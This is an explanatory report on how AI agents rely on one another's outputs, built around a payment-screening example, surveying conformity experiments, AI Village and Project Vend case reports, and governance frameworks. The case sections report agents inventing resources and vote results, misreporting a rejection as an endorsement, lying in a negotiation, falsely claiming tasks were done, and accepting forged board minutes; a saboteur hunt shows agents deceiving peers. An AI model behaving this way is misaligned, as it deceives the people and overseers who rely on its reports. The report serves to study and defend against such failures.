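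On the HELM leaderboard, which covered 71 models, when both models in a pair missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

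The 60% applies only to questions that both models get wrong, so it is not the chance that a second model will endorse the first model's mistake. In an example where every number but the 60% is hypothetical, two models each answer 1,000 four-option questions and each gets 200 wrong. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both will be wrong on about 40 questions and will give the same wrong answer on about 13 of them. If the second model is instead wrong on half of the first model's mistakes, and they agree on 60% of those, they will give the same wrong answer on 60 questions, which is 30% of the first model's mistakes.

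| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 640 | 700 |
| Same wrong answer | 13 | 60 |
| Different answers | 347 | 240 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 2% | 8% |

In the correlated case, the second model endorses 60 of the first model's 200 mistakes, or 30%. Its agreement is still useful evidence, because it lowers the chance of an error from 20% to 8%. But an agent that assumed independence would put that chance at 2% and accept answers it ought to check.

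The 60% figure has no counterpart in the payment example. Each payee is either "compliant" or "blocked", so two agents that are both wrong about a payee always give the same verdict. The important measure there is the share of the first agent's misses that the second agent catches, which is *d* in the checking rule.

Kim and colleagues found that two models gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer or shared an architecture. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, each factor raised agreement by about seven percentage points. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for these factors. Some of this agreement may be less worrying than it sounds, because the measure treats all wrong answers alike. Good models may choose the same nearly correct answer, while weaker ones choose answers that make no sense.

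Studies before and after this one also found models giving the same wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and on some of them every model chose the same wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Legal questions are closer to sanctions screening than most exam questions are, although a screening agent can look up a name, unlike a model answering legal questions from memory.

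Shared errors also distort an agent's record. Kim and colleagues used some models to judge others, and each judge marked an answer correct if it matched its own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones. If the company used a language model to mark the screening agent's past verdicts, mistakes that both made would count as successes, and a reputation score based on those marks would be too high.

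Correlation between models also affects false alarms. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. Still, many customers' screening agents might similarly block an honest supplier whose name resembles one on the sanctions list, even if those customers use different models.

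### Correct answers abandoned under pressure

The models in these studies answered without seeing one another's answers. Agents in a pipeline often do see them, which can lead to conformity, a further kind of error in which an agent adopts its peers' answer because they gave it.

In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) used 3,299 reasoning questions to test how other agents' answers affect a model's own. Each model answered alone, then again after seeing answers that the researchers had written and attributed to six other agents. In the "wrong guidance" condition, all six gave the same wrong answer. In the "trust" condition, they gave correct answers in earlier rounds and a wrong one in the last. In the "doubt" condition, they gave wrong answers in earlier rounds and a correct one in the last. Nobody told the model which answers were right.

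The table gives the share of a model's originally correct answers that became wrong.

| Model | Wrong guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Average | 23.5% | 31.3% | 47.2% |

A good record made wrong peers more persuasive for four of the five models. For GPT-4o, the share of lost answers rose from 24.4% to 37.9%. In the same way, an attacker could earn the payment agent's trust with accurate verdicts before sending a false one.

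The doubt condition did even more damage on average, although the peers' final answer was correct. Weng and colleagues conclude that models come to doubt their peers more readily than to trust them. Several rounds of wrong answers in the prompt may instead have made the models reason worse in general. The measure also counts every correct answer that became wrong, including any that would have changed if the model had simply answered the question twice.

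Models do not always report that their peers influenced them. Weng and colleagues took cases where a model had conformed and asked it to explain its answer. Llama3 70B admitted the influence in 63% of these cases, but Qwen2 72B denied it in 97%. So the company could not rule out conformity by asking its payment agent whether the other agents had influenced it.

### The role of uncertainty

Following others is sometimes sensible. An agent with little confidence in its answer should give more weight to six peers who agree than a nearly certain agent should. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) lists *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2024) among the studies that found models conform more on difficult questions and when they are initially less certain.

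*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) tests the same idea with pressure from a prompt instead of from peers. The model chooses one of four answers. The researchers then suggest a fifth, which is always wrong, and ask the model to keep its choice or switch. They relate how often the model switches to how uncertain it is, and conclude that uncertainty causes much of what looks like sycophancy.

The payment agent is therefore likely to conform most where conformity does the most harm. Suppose it opens the sanctions list and finds a name that resembles the payee's but is spelled differently, so it is unsure whether the two are the same firm. If three other agents have already reported "compliant", it may follow them, even though names like this are the ones they are most likely to get wrong.

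### Newer models and group labels

Soffer and colleagues repeated the basic experiment in 2026 with 12 open-weight models. When seven peers gave the same wrong answer, the models dropped their own answer for that one 13.3% of the time on average. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, did so in 40.8% of cases, and without it the average would be about 11%. When the researchers asked the models to reason before answering, the average for all 12 fell to 6.7%.

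These rates are lower than the ones Weng and colleagues found, but the questions, models and measures all differ, so the comparison does not show that newer models conform less. The study also leaves out the closed models that many companies would use in a payment pipeline.

It mainly examines whether models respond to who their peers are. In one version, the researchers told a model that it belonged to "Group Blue" and labelled its peers blue or green. The conformity rate was 16.4% when a blue majority gave wrong answers and 4.2% when a green majority did, although the colours meant nothing. The rate was 17.4% for peers labelled as AI and 11.8% for peers labelled as human. In the label experiment by Sun and colleagues, however, models rated answers labelled as human slightly higher, so the preferred label seems to depend on the task.

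The models had no more evidence against the green peers' answer than against the blue peers', so resisting the other group does not show better judgement. A model that discounts a group because of its label might also reject that group's correct answers.

Claims about safety had a similar effect. Conformity rose to 19.6% when peers who gave wrong answers were labeled "safety-aligned" and fell to 6.2% when they were labeled as not safety-aligned. An agent that advertised this label on its agent card could gain influence over the payment agent even if nobody had verified it.

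### Diverse models and blind votes

Using models from several developers should reduce shared errors somewhat, because models from the same developer share more errors. But adding weaker models can lower accuracy by more than the variety raises it. In the study of Colombian law, a majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of answers right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a simple vote does not show which one.

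Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their hiring simulation, where accuracy mattered more than diversity. Firms hired the most suitable applicants when each used one of the latest models, even though these models shared more errors than a random selection of models did.

Disagreement between agents may be more useful for flagging possible errors than for choosing the right answer. In the illustrative table for correlated errors, the two models disagree on 240 of 1,000 questions, and those include 140 of the first model's 200 mistakes. A company that checked the sanctions list only when two screening agents disagreed could catch many errors with relatively few checks, but it would miss every case where both agents made the same mistake.

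Soffer and colleagues recommend, but did not test, collecting each agent's answer before it sees any others, a procedure often called blind voting. By design, this would prevent peers from changing an agent's answer, but it would not remove errors the agents already share. The Colombian law models failed together without any discussion.

Agents that vote without seeing each other's answers also lose the benefit of correct advice. In the experiment by Weng and colleagues, correct peers raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 13.2 points and wrong peers lowered it by 14.9. If peers were equally likely to be wrong on easy and difficult questions, seeing their answers would improve GPT-4o's accuracy as long as they were right more than about 53% of the time. Real peers are more likely to fail on the questions that GPT-4o also finds difficult, so the threshold may be higher. A company can keep both the independent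 verdict and the peers' advice by recording the payment agent's verdict before showing it the others.

### Dissent and second thoughts

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people often agreed with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. They did so about 32% of the time when the group was unanimous, but only about 5.5% of the time when one other person gave the correct answer. Several researchers have tested whether a dissenting agent also makes language models less likely to agree with a wrong majority.

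Zhu and colleagues found that a devil's advocate reduced conformity, particularly in Gemma2 and Llama3, which had been more prone to conform. Conformity fell even when the devil's advocate was also wrong, which suggests that breaking unanimity matters apart from any information the dissenter provides.

Adding a dissenter does not always reduce conformity. In the trust condition of Weng and colleagues' experiment, one dissenter raised Qwen2 72B's conformity from about 30% to 40%. Soffer and colleagues found that a correct dissenter from the same group as the wrong majority made no significant difference. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the dissenter to the other group, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%. Discussion can also eliminate a correct minority view, as in a forecasting case described in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*,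 where agents criticised one another's views.

Asking a model to double-check its answer also has mixed effects. In the trust condition, double-checking reduced the share of correct answers Llama3 70B abandoned from 44.4% to 22.8%, but it raised Qwen2 72B's share from 30.5% to 45.0%, because Qwen often switched to the majority's answer when it checked. Instructions to think independently helped both models. Step-by-step reasoning halved conformity in the 2026 experiment, but Soffer and colleagues cite other research in which it also made models less willing to accept a *correct* consensus. A company would have to test any of these remedies on the model its payment agent uses, with cases where the other agents are right and cases where they are wrong.

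### Trust scores based on attention

He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, try to stop bad messages before they reach the receiving agent. They judge each message on factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, freedom from bias, clarity and quality of language. To do this, they measure how much attention a model gives the message, as Sun and colleagues did with author labels, rather than asking the model to assess it. A model computes attention in many parallel units called heads, and some heads respond more strongly to particular faults.

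To train the system, the researchers assembled more than 20,000 messages, in which each faulty message failed on only one dimension. The finished system works as follows:

1. A language model reads a message together with the task and the earlier conversation, and the system records how much attention each head gives to the message.
2. For each dimension, a simple statistical model converts these numbers into a probability that the message is faulty.
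3. If any probability exceeds a set threshold, the system withholds the message.
4. The system keeps a record for every sender. If it has flagged more than 80% of an agent's messages over the last 20 queries, it removes that agent.

He and colleagues tested the system against four published attacks on groups of agents, using Llama 3.1 8B. It detected between 77% and 90% of the malicious messages, while a language model asked to rate the messages detected at most 68%. In runs without an attack, the system wrongly flagged 7% to 10% of messages.

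How much the system improved the final answers depended on the attack. One attack succeeded in 74% to 95% of cases without the system and in 14% to 25% with it. The other three did less damage without the system, and the system only partly reversed it. For example, when four connected agents answered physics questions, these attacks produced error rates of 64% to 75%. The system lowered the rates to 47% to 49%, compared with 40% with no attack and no defence. Filtering also reduced accuracy when there was no attack. The paper's text gives this loss as under 2%, but its results show losses of up to 4.1 percentage points.

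A false "compliant" would be difficult for this system to catch. The word is clear, relevant, grammatical and free of contradiction, so only its factual accuracy is in doubt. He and colleagues judge accuracy using attention and, if the score falls in an uncertain range, have another model check the claim with a Google search. For a payment, the equivalent would be checking the sanctions list. The rule for removing agents would not help much either, because a screening agent that sent one false clearance in a thousand would never come close to the 80% limit.

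## What has been observed in running systems

In the experiments, researchers could count errors because they knew the right answers in advance. Open-ended work has no such answers to check against, and most public knowledge of agents' mistakes in it comes from the organisations that run the agents.

### The list of 93 contacts

In 2025 AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI systems can do, set up the AI Village, where several language models each had a computer and internet access and shared a group chat. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* describes how the agents tried to gather 100 people to celebrate a story they had written. By the time of the mistake, the four agents were o3 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. They ran for two hours a day.

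o3 had already invented a budget and a phone while looking for a venue. The invitations then went wrong as follows:

1. o3 claimed to have a mailing list of 93 people. No such list existed.
2. o3 instructed Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".
3. All four agents spent four days trying to recover the contacts, while several people told them repeatedly that the file had never existed.
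4. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk. Sonnet's version added three venues, and o3 eventually included some media outlets.
5. The agents gave up and accepted that there had never been a list.

Before the second step, the only support for the list was o3's word. Afterwards there was also a file with "export" and "93" in its name, as if somebody had exported 93 contacts from somewhere. An agent that found the file could mistake it for a second source, although it only repeated o3's claim.

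AI Village's account gives the order of events but does not describe how each agent interpreted the file, so we can only infer that the file helped persuade them. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, blames "sycophantic agreement" for spreading the belief and puts the time lost at more than eight hours. That would be the same conformity that experiments have measured. But the agents also tended to take claims at face value and write them into their memory files, so they may have started each session already treating the list as fact.

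The agents could have checked who created the file and when. Sonnet had made it after o3's instruction, so it could not be a record of anything earlier. Opening the file would not have settled the matter, because an empty export looks the same whether the contacts were lost or never existed. The agents could also have refused to search until o3 produced one address from the list that they could trace to a source.

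The people in the chat offered evidence that did not come from o3. But the agents had some reason to discount it, because visitors to the same chat also asked for emails about budgies and encouraged the agents to look at pictures of cats.

Sonnet did catch o3 another time during the same project. According to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, visitors voted on whether o3 should remain the leader, and o3 announced a result in its own favour without checking the votes. Sonnet checked them and found that 9 of the 13 were against o3, which then gave up the position.

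Sonnet could refute the claim about the vote because it could count the votes. A claim that a document exists somewhere is harder to refute, because a failed search may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. In the payment example, "this payee is not on the sanctions list" is like the claim about the vote, provided that the payment agent can open the list. "A lawyer approved this supplier last year" is like the claim about the 93 contacts, so the payment agent should ask for the approval itself before acting on the claim.

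### A rejection that became an endorsement

Later in 2025, AI Digest told the Village's agents to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International replied. Two of its representatives turned the tool down, one writing to Opus 4.1 and the other to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". In later emails, agents wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, had adopted it, and was deploying it globally. Sonnet 4.5 also credited Heifer with testing the tool's loading speed, but o3 had run that test.

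Opus 4.1 already had the evidence to reject Sonnet's claim, because its memory contained its own rejection from Heifer next to the "social proof". It repeated the claim in its emails anyway. Similarly, even if the company showed its payment agent a log of the failed search behind a "compliant" verdict, the agent would still have to notice the conflict and stop.

Some of the false claims about Heifer might have appeared even without Sonnet's message. When the agents later promoted a puzzle game to journalists, most of them began to invent facts after five to ten emails, without a misleading message from a peer to prompt them.

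AI Digest could trace the claim because it had the emails, the chat, the agents' memories and a record of their reasoning. Much of this material is public on the Village's website, whereas few companies would let outsiders inspect their payment logs. Kozobarich describes following the daily runs as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

### An agent that approves another's decisions

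In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small office shop. In the second phase, they added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, and Claudius had to ask Cash before treating customers leniently.

Cash refused more than 100 of these requests but granted about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items, but Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also cost the shop revenue.

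The high approval rate does not by itself show that Cash was too lenient, because Claudius may have sent mostly reasonable requests, and Anthropic did not count how many approvals were mistakes. Anthropic's staff judged that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which they attribute to both agents running on the same model. Anthropic also changed the tools, instructions and models during the project, so the drop in discounts may not be entirely due to Cash.

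An illegal contract is more direct evidence of a shared blind spot. An engineer asked to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 each, under which one side would pay the other if the market price changed. A second agent reviewed the deal, and neither agent saw a problem. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan. A single case cannot show whether an agent on a different model would have caught the error.

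Anthropic had more success with procedures than with Cash, the manager agent. It told Claudius to look up prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but they were more realistic. The research provided evidence from outside the two agents, whereas Cash mostly added another opinion from the same model.

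The *Wall Street Journal* later tried the two agents in its newsroom. In an article carried by To Vima, Joanna Stern reports that another reporter, Katherine Long, gave Claudius forged board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Cash, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything in the machine became free.

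Cash could identify the sender of the message but had no good evidence that the board existed. It could have asked Andon Labs, which had set up both agents. Stern could read the agents' private chat, so the handoff is well documented, but its cause is less certain. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius had lost track of its goals because too much conversation had accumulated in its working memory. The model also had fewer safeguards than the versions Anthropic offers users.

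### Deals that went through

Agents also rely on one another when they trade. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Once trading began, no person approved a deal or intervened in a negotiation. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

Each agent had to rely on the other's description of an item and on its promise that the owner would hand it over. This was fairly safe because the traders were volunteers from one office and Anthropic had promised to carry out the deals. Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, so the project is weak evidence about trade between strangers' agents.

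A successful deal does not prove that the messages behind it were true. Two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. During the negotiation, one agent falsely claimed that it had been busy moving house. The claim did no harm, and the visit went ahead.

The employees were also poor judges of how well their agents had traded. In two simulated markets, Anthropic randomly gave some of them a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The same item sold for $3.64 less on average when Haiku sold it. Yet on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides, the employees rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's deals 4.05. A company that judged its screening agent by staff satisfaction could similarly overlook a serious decline in the agent's work.

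### Why case reports give no failure rate

Tekofsky calls the events in the Village "existence proofs", meaning they show what agents can do but not how often they do it. Each model had a single running copy with its own memory, so another copy of o3 might never have invented the contacts. The models have also changed. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of inventing resources, although it had spent less time in the Village. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation of OpenAI's agents by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The investigation similarly shows that agents can act on their peers' messages for days without permission to collaborate.

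Calculating a failure rate also requires counting the handoffs that went well. Fortune (2026) describes businesses run by Andon Labs in which a lead agent has sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. Such a business needs many handoffs to operate, but news reports rarely mention the uneventful ones.

Activity counts alone are not enough to calculate an agent's failure rate. AI Digest's *o3*, a profile of the model's time in the Village, counts 7,357 messages. Dividing the number of known false claims by that total would not give a failure rate, because many of the messages may have contained nothing for another agent to rely on, and nobody has checked every claim in the rest.

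AI Digest ran a contest in which agents tried to win as many computer games as possible. Agents announced which games they were beating, and others copied them. Tekofsky reports that the copiers scored higher than they would have on their own. When AI Digest repeated the contest without shared information, agents stayed with the first game they tried. Relying on peers therefore helped, even though some reports of progress were false. For example, Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at mahjong without having matched any pieces.

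Case reports are also more likely to include mistakes that somebody can see, such as the free snacks in the newsroom. In *Agents of Chaos*, a collection of eleven case studies, some agents said they had finished a task when the state of the computer system contradicted them. Such a claim looks normal until someone inspects the system. A false "compliant" also looks normal until someone checks it, so it may never appear in a published case.

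According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious incidents. This would solve part of the problem, but the log would include only failures that somebody had noticed. To estimate how often handoffs fail, a company would also have to check a random sample of apparently successful ones against independent evidence.

Researchers can avoid these problems by setting the facts themselves, as Anthropic did in a laboratory test described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). An agent chose, for example, between routes it could not see, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to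 62%. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but a payment agent with a single screening agent has no second report to compare.

Agents that are looking for a liar may also be better at detecting one than these case reports suggest. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a saboteur hunt in the Village in 2026. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 deceived the other agents, each on its second attempt. DeepSeek became so suspicious that Tekofsky calls it paranoid.

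### What developers disclose

A company that cannot learn failure rates from case reports may not find them in a vendor's documentation either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) searched public documents on 30 prominent agents and invited the developers to correct the results. Only four of the agents had their own published safety documentation: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no information about third-party testing.

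Testing the underlying model is a poor substitute for testing the agent itself, because an agent also has tools, a memory and rules about when to act, and a fault in any of these can produce a false report. A vendor could publish excellent scores for its model without revealing whether its screening agent writes "compliant" when a search fails.

Six of the 30 agents supported A2A, the protocol for delegating work between agents, and all six were business platforms. Across all business platforms, safety information was missing from 66% of the relevant entries, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. For many business platforms, public documents do not make clear whether a customer can monitor each run. Almost all of the agents outside China used GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a company that buys two agents from different vendors may still get two that run on the same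 model.

Where documents are missing, a vendor may still have run the tests and shared the results privately with customers. Only four of the developers gave Staufer and colleagues substantive comments. The index also leaves out internal systems and agents built for one field, so it would not include a bank's own sanctions screener. It is evidence of what an outsider can find out about the agents, but it does not measure how safe they are.

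### The nearest case to the payment

None of these cases involves a payment agent that released money because another agent had wrongly cleared the payee. The compromised fraud-detection agent in FINOS's framework is a hypothetical example of such a failure.

The onion contract comes closest, since two agents running on the same model were ready to go ahead with an illegal deal. But Cash had seen the proposed terms, whereas the payment agent sees only a verdict. An employee could also read the agents' discussion of the contract, so the mistake became visible before any money moved. Anthropic had given Claudius no access to a payment system, so that it would always have to ask a person before buying anything.

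## What risk frameworks and laws mean by trust

Anthropic required a person to approve Claudius's purchases, and regulators tend to take a similar approach. Most official texts on AI treat trust as something people have in a system. They contain much less about systems that act on another system's output.

### Trust in a system

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance. It defines a trustworthy AI system as one that is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair with harmful bias managed. The people and organisations that build, deploy or run the system, which NIST calls "AI actors", judge whether it has these properties. They can assess an AI agent, but the framework does not include agents among the assessors.

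In the payment example, validity matters most. The company would need objective evidence that the screening agent suits its intended use, which means testing it on sanctioned names, including transliterated ones. The framework also calls for documenting a system's limits and how people may use and oversee its output. Its provisions on third-party software would cover a screening agent bought from a vendor.

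Whether any of this applies to the handoff between agents depends on what the company counts as the system. If it assesses each agent separately, it may accept a screening agent that misses 10% of violations. A payment agent that releases money whenever the screening agent reports "compliant" also works as specified. Neither assessment covers the unlawful payments released because the screening agent missed a violation. If the company assesses the two agents together, validity has to mean that they do not release unlawful payments.

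Reid and colleagues favour testing the whole system, because agents that are safe individually can still fail in combination. They suggest introducing faults, such as corrupted intermediate outputs or contradictory tool results, at the handoffs of a test system and measuring whether the other agents contain or amplify them. The company in the example could change some verdicts from "blocked" to "compliant" and count the payments that go out, and it would find that the payment agent sends all of them.

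*TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) reviews 180 studies on trust, risk and security in systems of several language-model agents. It still defines trust as a *user's* willingness to rely on an AI system. A system is trustworthy if it deserves that trust by consistently behaving safely, fairly and predictably. Here the user would be the finance director who accepts the pipeline's results.

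The review stresses that language models' outputs vary at random, which makes results hard to repeat and audit. In response, a company might screen each order several times and keep a trace of every run. This would expose a screening agent whose verdicts vary, but an agent that always searches only one spelling would give the same wrong verdict each time.

Raza and colleagues' discussion of handoffs is mostly about attackers, who might steal an agent's credentials, imitate a trusted peer or plant instructions that spread from agent to agent. They also propose a "Component Synergy Score" for the quality of collaboration between agents, but they ran no benchmark tests. Such a score would help the company only if it counted the false verdicts that the payment agent accepted, since those handoffs appear to have gone well.

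### The human overseer in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, explicitly addresses over-reliance. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

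These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The payment example probably falls outside both groups. The Act's list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and does not mention checking a firm's suppliers against a sanctions list.

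If the Act did apply, the company would need an overseer, but Article 14 does not require her to approve each payment. She could watch the pipeline as a whole while the payment agent acted on verdicts nobody had read. The warning about automation bias would apply only to her, although it is the payment agent that automatically relies on a verdict of "compliant".

Having her read all 9,330 cleared payments in the illustrative example is hardly realistic, since it would take about 155 hours at one minute each. Reid and colleagues describe how overloaded reviewers start to trust the output too much, approve requests by reflex and eventually lose the skill to judge them. They suggest capping each reviewer's load and slipping known errors into the queue to see how many the reviewer catches. The company could also test its payment agent with known errors.

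Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors in the system or its environment, including errors that arise from interaction with other systems. A false "compliant" from another agent is such an error, so the provider of a high-risk payment agent would have to address it, though the article doesn't specify how.

The other provision is a rule in Article 14 for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule requires a check between an output and the action that relies on it, which the payment example lacks. But it applies only to this use, and people must do the checking.

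### Guidance written for agents

OWASP (2025) lists ten risks for applications built on agents. OWASP describes its generative AI project as an open-source community of experts, so the list has no legal force of its own. Two entries concern handoffs between agents. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, "insecure inter-agent communication" covers unauthenticated or unprotected messages, which let an attacker pose as another agent or inject instructions. "Cascading failures" covers errors in one agent that spread through connected workflows.

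Authenticating every verdict would deal with the first risk. The case of the misspelled firm belongs under cascading failures. The only entry with "trust" in its title, "human-agent trust exploitation", is again about people, specifically human operators who approve harmful actions because of polished explanations.

OWASP says adopters have already experienced these risks. However, when it goes through the list, it names incidents for memory poisoning and rogue agents but none for the two entries on handoffs.

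Singapore has a framework for any organisation that deploys agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, announced the first version on 22 January. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework covers agents a company buys as well as those it builds. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update on 20 May added best practices and case studies on subjects including multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias.

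The January version was already useful for handoffs. Reid and colleagues cite it for taint tracing, in which software tags each piece of data or instruction with its origin and keeps the tag through every later stage. If a supplier wrote "pre-approved, skip ownership checks" on an invoice, the note would reach the payment agent marked as the supplier's words. But the misspelled firm would still get its money, because the tag on the verdict shows where the verdict came from, not whether it is right.

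In January 2026, NIST asked for public comments on how to secure AI agents, and in February it published a concept paper on their identity and authorisation. Both were consultations and imposed no requirements. They focus more on who sent a message and under what authority than on whether its content is true.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, covers agents at greater length than the first edition did. According to Reid and colleagues' summary of the report, people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail, and interactions between agents add further risks. This is a good reason to worry about handoffs between agents, but the report imposes no duties.

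### Three tiers and three grounds for trust

In most of these texts, the party that trusts is a person. Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute, in their August 2026 report, also describe agents as trusting. They argue that an agent needs some model of how its counterparty will behave in order to plan, and that having such a model amounts to taking a stance of trust.

Their framework sorts deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share:

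- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent.
- Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, which they negotiate among themselves or which a platform sets for them.
- In open environments, no authority governs all the agents, and any shared standards are voluntary.

If the company runs both the screening agent and the payment agent, it is in the first tier. Reid and colleagues would probably keep it there even if a vendor ran the screening agent for it, since they count an organisation and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent. This classification is lenient, because such a vendor could replace the model without telling the company. A bank that offered its own screening agent to many firms under common terms would fit the second tier better.

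A company can also misjudge which tier it is in. If a supplier starts using an agent to write its invoices and answer questions about them, the company's payment pipeline contains an agent it does not govern, even if no one there has noticed. The report's "organisation" can be a single department, so a finance team and a compliance team with different priorities may need to agree on rules of their own.

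The basis for trust differs by tier. Under singular governance, the company knows each agent directly, which Reid and colleagues call trust by provenance. Under federated governance, trust in the participants comes from the shared framework and its operator. In open environments, an agent can judge another only by its observed behaviour, which a hostile agent can manipulate.

Direct knowledge is mainly knowledge of who an agent is and how somebody configured it, although it sounds like the strongest of these. Reid and colleagues place two failures in the tier where a single organisation knows all its agents: errors that spread from agent to agent, and groups of agents that agree on a wrong answer. Anthropic and Andon Labs set up both Claudius and Cash, but neither agent noticed that the onion contract was illegal.

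A third party's assurance is only as reliable as the checks behind it. For example, a platform that has verified a bank's identity can confirm that a screening agent belongs to that bank. The platform would also need to have tested the agent's verdicts to vouch for them.

Trust based on observed behaviour has the most obvious weaknesses. An attacker can keep a clean record until an important payment comes up. It can also register many identities that praise one another, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could establish only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Honest agents can also distort a reputation, because language models that pass on reports about others tend to give praise more weight than criticism. Reid and colleagues therefore advise treating every counterparty in an open environment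 as a possible adversary, however cooperative it seems.

That advice is sound for strangers, but a company should still consider observed behaviour in the other tiers. It may know how the screening agent works without knowing how often the agent misses a transliterated name, so it still needs to plant test orders. Because the company chooses the test cases itself, the result is much harder to manipulate than a reputation score. Knowing how the agent works then helps the company judge how long the result will remain valid, for example because it can see when somebody has changed the search tool.

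### Who can apply the controls

Reid and colleagues offer a set of controls for companies to choose from, without prescribing any. Three of these controls are directly relevant to the payment example.

A structured handoff replaces free text with fixed fields. The screening agent might have to fill in the verdict, the spellings it searched, the version of the sanctions list and whether it checked the payee's owners. An ordinary program could then reject a report with an empty field. A provenance record marks which files and statements an agent generated and which somebody has verified, and the company instructs its agents to give the verified ones more weight. Provenance here describes a piece of information, whereas trust by provenance concerns the agent itself. The third control checks the system's final output against the original task. In the payment example, the task was to pay suppliers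 lawfully, so the check would have to go back to the sanctions list rather than rely on the word "compliant" in a report.

Who can apply each control changes from tier to tier.

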